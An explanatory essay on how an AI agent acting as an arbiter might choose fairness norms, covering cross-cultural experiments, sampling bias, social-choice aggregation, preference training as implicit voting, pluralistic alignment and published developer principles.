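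Nobody can survey these better-informed people. The closest thing to evidence on this case is an experiment by Belguise and colleagues with students at elite universities in China and France. Students could change how tokens were split between a winning and a losing worker, starting from 12 to 0 for some students and 7 to 5 for others. As a group, the Chinese students gave the loser almost the same amount after a lottery as after a contest of performance. But when the researchers excluded everyone who had left the starting split unchanged, the remaining Chinese students clearly distinguished luck from merit. When the split started at 12 to 0, they also gave the loser about as much as the remaining French students did.

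If people would lose their reluctance to intervene once better informed, an idealised Chinese population might choose as the French one does, and the arbiter would share the prize. But removing everyone who left a 12/0 split unchanged also removes anyone who sincerely thinks the winner should keep the money, so the rest were bound to look more generous. The result supports the idealised reading only if reluctance explains most of the unchanged 12/0 splits. The Chinese students also tended to leave 7/5 splits unchanged, which is some evidence that it does.

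Other research also makes it harder to say what people in China consider fair. Urban (2025), in *Inequality acceptance in China*, summarises a survey in which people there considered hard work and talent much fairer sources of inequality than luck. An experiment by Telle and Tjøtta, cited by Belguise and colleagues, found that more people chose not to redistribute when that option was more prominent. A developer who wants people's considered judgment therefore has to decide which way of asking reveals it, which facts they should know, and how long they should reflect. In each decision, she could end up presenting her own opinion as theirs.

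### Where a population ends

Any reference population larger than a single user needs a boundary, and where it is drawn can change the norm. Hadza proposers offered 40% on average in the largest camp and 27% in the smaller ones. That 13-point gap is wider than the gap between many separate peoples in the same project. The Tsimane in Bolivia and the Gnau in Papua New Guinea differed by one point, and the Hadza as a whole differed from the Au by ten. An agent set to the overall Hadza average of 33% would match neither the largest camp nor the smaller ones.

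Setting the agent's fairness norm separately for each camp would fit the data better, but people move freely between camps. If a man left the large camp last week, the agent would have to decide whether he still follows that camp's norm.

If the developer instead drew boundaries wherever the norm changes, she would be using people's norms to define the population whose norms she wants to measure. She could keep dividing until each population had one member, which would mean following the individual user. To stop earlier, she needs a reason other than their norms to group people together, such as a shared law or a habit of settling disputes with one another. A camp whose members came from several places might still count as one population if they settled disputes with one another.

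### Who speaks for India

*Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, 2021) gives developers reasons to be cautious about treating the average of the roughly 3,000 participants in India as the Indian view. The researchers interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who work with marginalised communities in India. They focus on algorithms that discriminate between groups, but much of what they report about whose views reach developers also applies to norms of sharing.

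Half of all Indians had no internet access, according to Sambasivan and colleagues, and most of that half were women, people in rural areas and Adivasis, the indigenous peoples of South Asia. Going door to door doesn't fully solve the problem. Several interviewees described household surveys in which the head of the family, usually a man, answered for the women, and the interviewer recorded his answers as theirs. Suppose 60% of men and 40% of women would leave the six dollars with the winner, and men give a third of the answers recorded as women's. The recorded figure for women would be 47%, so the measured gap between the sexes would be 13 points instead of 20.

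Hiring local engineers has similar limits. Interviewees described India's AI engineers as largely men from privileged castes and classes, and one asked, "fairness for who?" Local data can also be unrepresentative. Police in eight states used a foreign face recognition system that the supplier had retrained on photographs of Indian film stars, who are overwhelmingly fair-skinned and able-bodied and so did not represent most Indians.

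India's institutions also complicate the claim that Indians accept luck. The constitution provides for reservations, which are quotas for groups including Adivasis and Dalits, the people the caste system treats as lowest. Nearly all the interviewees discussed reservations as a possible basis for fairness in algorithms. People are born into a caste, so these quotas correct for one kind of luck. Someone can consistently support them and still let a stranger keep a lottery prize. But an arbiter that learned "luck is fair" from the lottery and applied it to scholarships would conflict with a constitutional principle.

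The study has a milder version of the problem it describes. Its interviewees were experts speaking about communities, and the interviews were in English, which about 10% of Indians understand. All five researchers say they come from privileged positions of class or caste. The study is good evidence that some people's views are missing, but a developer would have to ask those people to learn what they think about the six dollars.

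### Norms that disadvantage the people who hold them

If the developer asks the people a norm disadvantages, they may say that people like themselves should get less. This may be what philosophers call an adaptive preference, one that someone has adjusted to fit poor options. An arbiter that follows such a norm may continue an injustice with its victims' apparent approval.

Belguise and colleagues may have found an example among their Chinese students. Those from working-class and farming families were especially likely to leave the starting split alone, while those whose families had closer ties to the private sector showed no such reluctance. The researchers interpret the reluctance as a weak sense of political agency, meaning that these students did not think they could bring about redistribution. If so, an arbiter that copied them would be basing its decisions about pay on their feeling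 of powerlessness.

Poorer people sometimes accept less inequality, however. Norwegian teenagers from poor and less educated families equalised pay more often than others did. Almås and colleagues suggest that people may adopt views that make them feel better about their own position, which would make poor people more favourable to equality and rich people less so. A developer who dismissed only the norms that seemed too accepting of inequality would correct for one bias but not the other.

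She also needs to be careful about calling a norm adaptive, because she could use the label to overrule anyone she disagrees with. She could check whether people keep the norm when they can object privately and without penalty, and how they behave when they can avoid the rule. A researcher whom Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed had found women in India taking out loans in the names of male relatives to avoid what they saw as a bias against women in credit scoring. A system trained on those records would learn that men are reliable borrowers, although the women had repaid the loans and plainly did not endorse the bias.

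### Forty million decisions by volunteers

A very large sample can still represent the wrong people. For *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories through a website where visitors chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. These visitors had internet access and chose to take part. Most of those who answered questions about themselves were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties.

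More visitors of the same kind would not have corrected the bias. Suppose 60% of men and 40% of women favour an option, so 50% of a population with equal numbers of each favour it. If 70% of the sample are men, the estimate will be close to 54%, whether the sample contains ten thousand people or forty million.

Researchers can correct for sex, age and education by weighting answers, but they cannot correct this way for volunteers' interest in moral puzzles, which they never measured. Gallup's thousand or so respondents per country are therefore a better guide to how the six dollars should be divided than a million volunteers would be. Gallup did not ask them whom a car should spare, so they would be a poor guide to that question.

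### Two populations in one dealing

The arbiter's two workers may belong to populations with different norms. Suppose a Norwegian worker thinks a six-dollar lottery prize should be split equally and a Chinese worker thinks the winner should keep it. If the Chinese worker wins, he claims six dollars and the Norwegian worker claims three, so together they claim nine. If the Norwegian worker wins, she claims three dollars and he claims nothing, so three dollars go unclaimed.

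An arbiter might try to respect both norms by always following the winner's. When the Chinese worker wins, he gets all six dollars, and when the Norwegian wins, each gets three. Over many lotteries he averages 4.50 dollars and she averages 1.50, so she gets less because she is willing to share. Following the loser's norm reverses these figures, so each rule favours one worker even though both sound impartial.

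Each worker gets an average of three dollars whether the arbiter always splits the prize or always leaves it with the winner. Using one rule for dealings between these two therefore seems fairer than switching between their norms, though this is not a reason to prefer either rule. The arbiter also shouldn't infer either worker's view from their nationality, since many Norwegians would let the winner keep the prize and many people in China would share it.

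### Later generations and changing norms

People who are not yet born have no norms to measure. They have little stake in one lottery prize, but they would have a large stake in how an AI system divided an aquifer's water between this year's farmers and those of 2080. The developer could ask only members of the generation that gains from using more now, which would be like asking only the winner about the six dollars. She could instead ask them to divide the water between two later generations. They would then be closer to spectators, although they might still care more about their own grandchildren.

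Weights based on population will also shift as China's population falls and Nigeria's grows, even if nobody in either country changes their views about luck.

People also change their views of fairness. Respondents who were 18 when Gallup surveyed them in 2018 are now about 26, and Almås and colleagues review evidence that experience can change fairness views within a few years or even within one experiment. People who had been unemployed became less willing to recognise that others had earned their money. In a laboratory, people who had lost a tournament later gave more to other losers. There was also some evidence that doing better at school led young Kenyan women in an education programme to hold more meritocratic views.

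An arbiter that kept the 2018 figures indefinitely would hold people to views they may have given up. If it changed its rule with every new survey, nobody could plan around it. The developer could announce a review date and apply any change only to jobs that start afterwards. But by then, the people she surveys will have spent years dealing with AI agents, which may have changed what they consider fair.

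### How the choice acts back on people

Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, examine this kind of influence in a mathematical model of the ultimatum game with 100 simulated human proposers and 100 simulated human receivers. Each proposer offers either 50% or 10%, and each receiver either accepts both offers or refuses the 10% offer. From time to time, a simulated person tends to copy another player in the same role if that player earned more. The simulated people can also copy the AI agents, which never change their own strategy.

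Song and colleagues compare AI proposers that always offer half with AI receivers that always refuse offers of 10%. When earnings only weakly influence whom people copy, one AI receiver is enough to make it the norm among the simulated people to offer half and refuse low offers. One AI proposer also makes even offers the norm among human proposers, but it only partly establishes the refusal of low offers among human receivers. When people almost always copy whoever earned more, it takes about 58 AI receivers to establish these norms, and AI proposers alone have no effect. A mixture also works, such as 20 AI receivers and 38 AI proposers.

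The payoffs help explain the difference. If every receiver accepts 10%, a low offer earns its proposer 90% of the money and a fair offer earns 50%. If half the receivers refuse low offers, a low offer earns only 45% on average, so proposers who copy the more successful strategy switch to fair offers. Generous AI proposers give receivers no financial reason to start refusing, because a receiver who accepts everything always earns at least as much as one who refuses low offers.

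A third kind of AI agent offers half only to receivers who would refuse anything less and gives everyone else 10%. This rewards receivers for refusing, and fair offers spread with fewer of these agents than of either other kind. The model assumes that the agent knows in advance what each receiver will accept. In real life, such an agent would make its lowest offers to people like the Tsimane and the Aché, who accepted every offer, until they learned to refuse low ones.

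The simulated people care only about earnings, choose between two offers and meet everyone equally often. Real responders refuse low offers for reasons other than earnings, and nobody has shown that a few strict agents can change a town's norms. Song and colleagues also assume from the start that an even split is fair. When they varied the high and low offers, the high offer usually still spread, so the same process could also spread a demand for 40%. The norm that spreads in the model is the one its designers gave the agents, whether or not it suits the people who follow it.

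## Combining the norms of many populations

A developer who doesn't want to pick a single reference population has to combine the norms of several, and the obvious way is to average them. In the ultimatum game, the Lamalera whale hunters of Indonesia offered 57% of the money and the Machiguenga of Peru offered 26%. An agent that followed the average of these two norms would offer 41.5%, which is within the 40% to 45% range that is usual for university students.

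That offer suits neither village. Machiguenga responders accepted nine in ten offers of 20% or less, so a Machiguenga user's agent would give money away and get almost nothing in return. The same offer is 15.5 points below the average in Lamalera. The result also depends on which populations are included, since adding the Quichua, who offered 25%, lowers it to 36%.

### Five ways to count a hundred opinions

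Averaging opinions within one population causes a similar problem. In the version of the translators' job where the client paid more for the second translator's language, a meritocrat would pay the first translator 600 of the 900 dollars, an egalitarian 450 and a libertarian 300. Suppose the developer asks 100 people, of whom 45 are meritocrats, 30 libertarians and 25 egalitarians.

She also asks for their second choices. The meritocrats choose the equal split. The libertarians choose pay by hours, which at least rewards work. The egalitarians see the two unequal splits as equally unequal, so they choose the one that pays the second translator more because she is poorer.

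| Method | First translator's pay |
|---|---|
| Mean of the proposed payments | 472.50 dollars |
| Median of the proposed payments | 450 dollars |
| Most first choices | 600 dollars |
| Borda count | 600 dollars |
| Instant runoff | 300 dollars |

Nobody proposed the mean. The median, the middle figure when all 100 proposals are ordered by size, is the proposal of the egalitarians, the smallest group. Counting first choices favours the meritocrats' option, pay by hours, although 55 people prefer another option. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, so pay by hours gets 120 points, the equal split 95 and the libertarian split 85. Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first choices, the equal split, and transfers its 25 ballots to the libertarian split, which then wins by 55 to 45.

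Majority votes on two options at a time don't settle the matter either. Pay by hours beats the equal split by 75 to 25, the equal split beats the libertarian split by 70 to 30, and the libertarian split beats pay by hours by 55 to 45. Whichever payment the developer picks, a majority would prefer another, a result known as Condorcet's paradox.

Such disagreements between methods are a standard topic in social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known methods each rank a different option first.

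### What no method can do

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this isn't a matter of finding a cleverer method. He asked for a way to rank three or more options that meets these conditions:

- It gives a complete ranking without cycles, whatever the ballots.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the ranking.
- How it ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two.
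- No single person's ballot always decides the result.

Arrow showed that no method meets them all. The Borda count breaks the third condition in the translators' case. It ranks pay by hours above the libertarian split, but the same 100 people would have chosen the libertarian split if the equal split had not been an option. Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual conclusion that the third condition should be relaxed. Many workable methods then remain, and the developer has to choose among them.

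The theorem is about methods that must handle every possible set of ballots, but some sets have a clear majority winner. If everyone preferred the payment closest to their own figure, the libertarians' second choice would be 450 dollars instead of 600, and the equal split would beat both alternatives by a majority. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether people think of fair pay as an amount, where nearer is better, or as a principle, where a halfway figure may satisfy nobody. The 60-country study did not ask spectators for second choices, so a developer can't learn from its results which of these is closer to the truth.

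People may also misreport their views once they know how their answers will be used. If the agent pays the mean and the 30 libertarians claim to want zero for the first translator instead of 300, the payment falls by 90 dollars, to 382.50. The median stays at 450. Conitzer and colleagues point out that nobody can gain by exaggerating under the median, as long as each person only wants the result to be near their own figure, though they don't recommend so simple a method everywhere. Without that condition, every reasonable voting method sometimes rewards a dishonest ballot. Gallup's respondents in 2018 had little reason to exaggerate because no machine was going to follow their answers, but people would have a reason if their answers set an AI system's rules.

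In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum considers a more extreme form of manipulation than altering ballots, which is changing the makeup of the society itself through fertility policy or even genocide. If an AI system weighted norms by population, a government would, in principle, gain influence over it by increasing the number of people who share the government's views.

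### Strength of feeling

One way out of a cycle is to weight each view by how strongly people hold it. If the egalitarians barely mind which unequal split wins while the meritocrats feel strongly, the 55 to 45 majority for the libertarian split looks less important. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) finds two problems with this solution. First, the designer has to compare the strength of different people's views, and there is no natural unit for that. Second, many people hold values they refuse to trade against anything else. If one person thinks it absolutely wrong to take earned money and another thinks it absolutely wrong to leave a worker with nothing, the two views have infinite weight in opposite directions. The designer can cap the weights, but that misrepresents both people.

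Ratings record a little more of this strength than yes-or-no answers do. Ali and colleagues found that models trained on five-point ratings reduced toxicity about 22% more than models trained on a version with only two options. The two-option version also left out every neutral answer, so some of the gain may come from the five-point version having more data.

Baum's main argument is that a developer who defers to society still has to make ethical decisions. Before the system starts learning, the developer has to decide whose views count, how to find them out and how to combine them. The AI can't make these decisions for the developer, because its answers would depend on how it had been set up to learn. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it on Twitter, so a few persistent users taught it obscenities that most people didn't want. Nobody at Microsoft chose to weight people's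 views by how many messages they sent, but the design had that effect. An agent that learns fair division from its users' corrections would likewise give most weight to the people who complain most.

Baum and Slavkovik (2025; a different Baum) similarly conclude in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that combining people's opinions only moves the moral commitments elsewhere, often to where they are harder to see. Asking people still has some value, because a developer who uses the median imposes much less of her own view than one who sets the payment herself.

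### The election inside ordinary training

Many developers already use a voting method without describing it as one. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer then fits a score r to every answer so that the probability that a rater prefers answer y to answer z is

P(y beats z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

and trains the model to produce answers with high scores. The formula treats disagreement as noise around a shared opinion. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain what happens when the disagreement is real. With unlimited comparisons and a separate score for each answer, the scores rank answers exactly as the Borda count does, by the chance that a random rater prefers an answer to a random rival.

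If the 100 people above were the raters, pay by hours would beat a random rival 60% of the time, while the equal split would win 47.5% of the time and the libertarian split 42.5%. Training would therefore favour pay by hours. Halpern and colleagues describe a general tendency to favour broadly acceptable answers over ones that some people love and others hate, which can make a model bland.

The result also depends on how many versions of each answer the raters see. Language models often produce the same answer in several wordings. Suppose the sample contains three wordings of the libertarian split and one wording of every other split, and raters are indifferent between the three wordings. The equal split does well against the libertarian one, so its average rises to about 59%, while pay by hours falls to 52.5%. The equal split now wins, though no rater's preferences have changed. Halpern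 and colleagues regard this sensitivity to near-copies as a particular danger for language models.

Some developers first replace the raters' split opinions with the majority's choice on each pair. According to Halpern and colleagues, this produces a different voting method, the Copeland rule, which scores each answer by the number of pairwise contests it wins. In the translators' case, each option wins one contest, so the scores tie and an incidental factor would decide the payment.

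Later training can make a model give one answer almost every time, even if that answer had only a narrow lead. In an idealised case, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β measures how strongly training favours high scores. With β = 10, if one answer scores 0.2 higher than another, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about seven. Real training has limited data and a model that must generalise across prompts, so the exact correspondence with the Borda count won't hold. But a developer who trains on disagreeing raters is still adopting some method of combining their judgements.

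### Giving more than one answer

Every method described so far produces one answer for everyone. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) instead ask how a system could represent several sets of values, and they define three forms of pluralism.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political scientist's term for the ideas that the public finds acceptable. A steerably pluralistic model takes on whatever perspective the user or developer specifies, such as a culture or a moral theory. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population give it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the last condition as

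P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where the left side is the model's probability of giving answer y to question x, the right side is the frequency of that answer among people, and g is the population. Researchers can only estimate the right side from samples, so the target is itself uncertain.

These forms work best for an adviser. A user who asks what the two translators should earn could read about all three splits, ask how most Norwegians would see it, or have the model simulate a survey. But an arbiter has to choose one split of the 900 dollars, and it binds both translators.

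An arbiter has to choose one split, so an Overton-pluralistic one can't just list all the reasonable answers. It could show both translators the reasonable splits before the job starts and let them agree on one, but if they don't agree, it needs another rule. Somebody also has to decide which answers are reasonable, and Sorensen and colleagues suggest polling people and setting a minimum level of support. With the 100 people above, a 20% threshold keeps all three views, while a 30% threshold removes the egalitarian one. If the threshold is too low, the model may present a fringe opinion as equal to a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues propose reporting how much support each answer has, which would help, but may also nudge people towards the most popular view.

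The method is becoming less resource-intensive to build. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, combined a main model with several smaller ones trained on data from different communities, and used another model to merge their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to present several perspectives.

A steerable arbiter works well when both translators share a norm, but when they don't, the developer must still decide whose perspective to specify. Steering by nationality also risks stereotyping people who disagree with most of their compatriots. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* adds that a changed answer doesn't show that steering worked, because the model may have moved towards a caricature. The developer has to compare the new answer with what people in that group actually think.

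A distributional arbiter would set the payment by lottery, giving the first translator 600 dollars with probability 45%, 300 with probability 30% and 450 with probability 25%. The average payment would be 472.50 dollars, the same as averaging the norms would give, but each possible payment matches a norm somebody holds. However, two translators who did identical jobs could get very different pay, and whoever disliked the result would want the agent to run again. Sorensen and colleagues warn against this kind of randomness when a system's behaviour has to be tightly controlled. Conitzer and colleagues see some merit in it for controversial questions, where always giving the same answer leaves out one side of the debate. That reasoning applies better to a chatbot that answers the same question thousands of times than to an agent that decides once how to pay two people.

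Training may also reduce this form of pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues report early evidence, from their own experiments and other people's, that standard alignment makes the distribution of a model's answers less similar to that of a population.

Conitzer and colleagues also raise the possibility that groups who disagree could each have their own AI system. A country, for example, could train a system on its own citizens' feedback. This would help most with disputes inside a country. If the translators lived in two countries, their two systems would still have to negotiate with each other over what is fair.

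### Choosing without knowing one's place

Other approaches look for a procedure that people with different norms could accept. The best known comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, who argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that fair principles are those people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society. Someone who does not know which of the two translators they will be has no reason to favour either.

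Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested the idea in five studies with 2,508 participants. In the basic task, members of a group harvested trees in separate fields, some dense with trees and others sparse. Participants chose between an AI assistant that raised the group's total harvest by working mainly in the dense fields and one that mainly helped the worst-off. People who didn't know which field they would have were more likely to choose the assistant that helped the worst-off, and more likely to endorse that principle when they reflected on it later. Weidinger and colleagues attribute this to greater attention to fairness rather than to political views or attitudes to risk.

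An older experiment, by the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, used groups instead of individuals. They asked 34 groups of five students in Poland, Canada and the United States to agree unanimously on a principle for distributing income. Each student would then be randomly assigned to one of five income classes and receive real money accordingly. If a group failed to agree, a random draw determined its members' pay.

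In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) repeated this experiment with groups of AI agents told to behave like college students. The main comparison used Google's Gemini models. They then ran the experiment with three Chinese models, and with three American ones from OpenAI and xAI.

| Principle agreed on | Students (34 groups) | Gemini (33) | Chinese models (33) | Other American models (33) |
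|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible minimum income | 1 | 0 | 14 | 4 |
| Highest average income | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Highest average with a guaranteed minimum | 23 | 29 | 15 | 21 |
| Highest average with a limit on inequality | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No agreement | 7 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

Students and Gemini agents both favoured a high average with a guaranteed minimum. Deck and colleagues emphasise that the agents were more uniform, with 29 of 33 agent groups choosing this option compared with 23 of 34 student groups. With so few groups, chance could plausibly explain the difference. However, the agents' individual rankings moved closer to their group's decision than the students' rankings did, which supports Deck and colleagues' reading.

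The choice of model mattered more. Chinese models chose the highest possible minimum in 14 groups, and the other American models did so in 4. It is too early to call this a cultural difference, because each set contains just three models, and the other American models chose the most popular principle in 21 groups, which is closer to the Chinese models' 15 than to Gemini's 29. Language also had a large effect. With English instructions, 30 of 34 groups chose a high average with a minimum and 4 failed to agree, while with Spanish instructions 17 chose it and 15 failed to agree. A developer who used AI agents as a cheap substitute for a human panel could therefore change the verdict by switching the model or the language.

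The students' favourite principle also doesn't settle the translators' case. The 900 dollars are fixed, so the average is 450 however the agent divides them. If the guaranteed minimum is 200 dollars, then 450/450, 600/300 and 300/600 satisfy the principle equally well. Only the highest possible minimum, which just one student group agreed on, leaves a single division, the equal one. Principles for a whole economy, where incentives change how much there is to share, don't automatically apply to splitting a fixed payment.

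### Learning a rule from votes

DeepMind researchers have also trained an AI system to design a sharing rule that most people would vote for. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), players with unequal starting wealth decided how much to invest in a shared project, and a rule determined how much of the proceeds each player got back. The system learned its rule by trial and error. Human players then earned real money under the AI's rule and under rival ones, and voted between them. The AI's rule won the majority vote against both standard rules and rules that human players had designed.

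The winning mechanism reduced the initial inequality and penalised free riders. A simple rule with both effects pays people according to the fraction of their own money that they put in. A player who invests 2 of her 2 coins then gets more back than one who invests 2 of his 10. This rule differs from both an equal split and payment by output. An advantage of the approach is that the system can find a rule that nobody on the panel would have proposed and then check whether people like it.

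However, the voters in one experiment don't represent everyone, so their votes don't fully support the paper's claim that its methods could produce policies that most humans prefer. Players in Muscat or Athens, where some students paid to fine generous partners, might vote for a different mechanism. Researchers could repeat the procedure there, since it needs only a game and a vote, but they would then have one winning rule for each population and still need a way to combine them. A majority can also vote for a rule that treats a minority badly, which Baum calls the tyranny of the majority.

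### Whether the procedure is Western

Rawls intended his theory as the best moral basis for a democratic society, as *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* notes, and did not offer the veil as a procedure for the whole world. The theory assumes free and equal individuals who can set aside their sex, caste and family when they choose principles. Someone who thinks that an elder's judgment should count for more than a young person's, or that duties to kin come before any agreement, may object to the set-up itself, whatever its result. One vote per person rests on a similar assumption of equality. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students came from three countries, so their agreement is poor evidence that people everywhere would agree.

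The veil is also less useful against cultural disagreement than against self-interest, because it works by hiding people's own position. Spectators in the 60-country study had no position to hide, yet they still disagreed sharply about luck. A Norwegian and a Chinese participant would presumably keep their views about luck behind the veil. Rawls's imagined choosers don't know their own values either, but no experimenter can make people forget their values. The veil might still narrow the gap somewhat, because imagining oneself as the loser is different from deciding about a stranger, but testing this would require running the experiment in both Norway and China.

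These procedures may still be acceptable to people outside the West, despite their Western origins. People with no interest in Rawls can see the point of having one person cut the cake and another choose the first piece. Researchers can find out whether the procedures are acceptable elsewhere by asking people there, including those to whom local custom gives the lowest status.

The philosopher Iason Gabriel, one of Weidinger's co-authors, has defended the more general idea that alignment is about fair process. In a 2020 paper on values and alignment, he argued that developers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse, rather than for the one true moral theory. He considered three ways of finding them: agreement on human rights, choice behind a veil of ignorance, and social choice. In 2025 he and Geoff Keeling described alignment as the fair treatment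 of claims. Everyone an AI system affects has a claim to a justification, and a developer can't justify the system to the second translator by saying that the first, who used it, found it helpful. The appropriate target is whatever principles come out of a fair process among the people affected.

Unlike "do what the user wants", this account explains why it is wrong for a delegate to serve its user by cheating someone else. It also allows different principles for different settings. But it needs some prior standard for a fair process, and people who disagree about fair shares may also disagree about that standard. Two translators who can't agree on pay may find it easier to agree on a neutral panel, but they might not.

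### A human-rights minimum

A less ambitious proposal is to set a minimum that applies everywhere and let local norms decide everything above it. The usual source for the minimum is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948. An agent could then split the translators' money equally in one country and by hours worked in another, but it could not pay one of them less for being a woman or a Dalit, whatever the local majority thought. The minimum would protect some of the people who lose most when an AI system copies local norms.

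The Declaration would leave less room for local variation than it first appears to. Article 23 gives everyone the right to equal pay for equal work. A strict reading could forbid the libertarian split, which pays the second translator four times as much per hour because clients happened to want her language. The article could also be read more loosely, as forbidding only discrimination, and translating a different language may not count as equal work. Someone has to choose between these readings, and a developer who did so would be settling a question on which the three fairness views disagree.

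The stronger objection is that the minimum also comes from particular cultures. Johnson and colleagues note that critics have accused the Declaration of privileging Western liberal values. When the General Assembly adopted it, with 48 votes in favour, none against and 8 abstentions, much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule and had no vote. But the drafters included the Chinese philosopher P. C. Chang, the Lebanese philosopher Charles Malik and the Indian reformer Hansa Mehta, who helped change "all men" to "all human beings" in the first article. States in Africa, South-East Asia and the Arab world have since written their own charters, which repeat many of the same rights.

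A developer can defend the minimum as the best-supported agreement available, though not as culturally neutral, since governments with very different traditions have accepted most of it. She can also give specific reasons for each right, which are stronger for a ban on slavery than for any exact standard of fair pay. But governments' signatures don't show what their citizens think. If people in some country clearly rejected part of the minimum, the developer would be overruling them, and she should admit it.

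Weak evidence suggests that language models preserve the values in such documents relatively well. In 2021, Johnson and colleagues asked an early version of GPT-3 to summarise texts from different cultures. The model summarised Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty, and an appeal by the German chancellor Angela Merkel to help refugees as a statement about immigration control. Values in texts from the United Nations and UNESCO, its cultural agency, changed less. Johnson and colleagues suggest that wording negotiated between many countries is less prone to such changes. Alternatively, such texts may be so common online that the model had learned them well. The study covers only a few documents and a model that no longer exists, so developers would have to check whether current models behave the same way.

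### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

The two best-known developers of language models have published principles that resemble a shared minimum with room for variation above it. For its first Claude constitution, in 2023, Anthropic took some principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and added others about considering non-Western perspectives. In the January 2026 constitution, Anthropic tells Claude to respect basic values that most people share, such as opposition to exploitation and support for fairness. It also asks Claude to act in ways that people with very different outlooks could reasonably accept, and to be wary of reducing the world's diversity.

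OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it first published in May 2024 and has revised several times. Under the February 2025 edition, models should answer most moral questions by describing the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking sides, except that they should plainly condemn clear violations of fundamental human rights, such as slavery, as wrong. This is close to Overton pluralism with a human-rights minimum, but it is advice for answering questions, so a model that has to pay out 900 dollars must still choose how to do so after describing three perspectives.

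Both companies have also consulted the public. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write a constitution. The participants, chosen to be roughly representative by age, sex, income and region, proposed principles on an online platform called Polis and voted on one another's proposals. About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own, and the public's version put more weight on objectivity and impartiality. Anthropic trained a model on it for research. That year, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to experiment with democratic ways of setting rules for AI. In August 2025, it reported how more than 1,000 people around the world had ranked possible answers to contentious prompts. OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec, then adopted some of the changes this suggested and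 declined others.

According to Deck and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers also used 2,556 questions from international surveys to compare their model's answers with those of people in different countries. Deck and colleagues object that this treats a country's distribution of opinions as the correct target for the model, and so derives an "ought" from an "is".

A thousand Americans can't represent the Au or the Tsimane, and an international sample of the same size would include only a handful of people from most places. The American participants favoured principles such as "be impartial", which don't determine how much the translators should be paid. In both exercises the company decided whom to ask, what to ask them and what to do with the answers.
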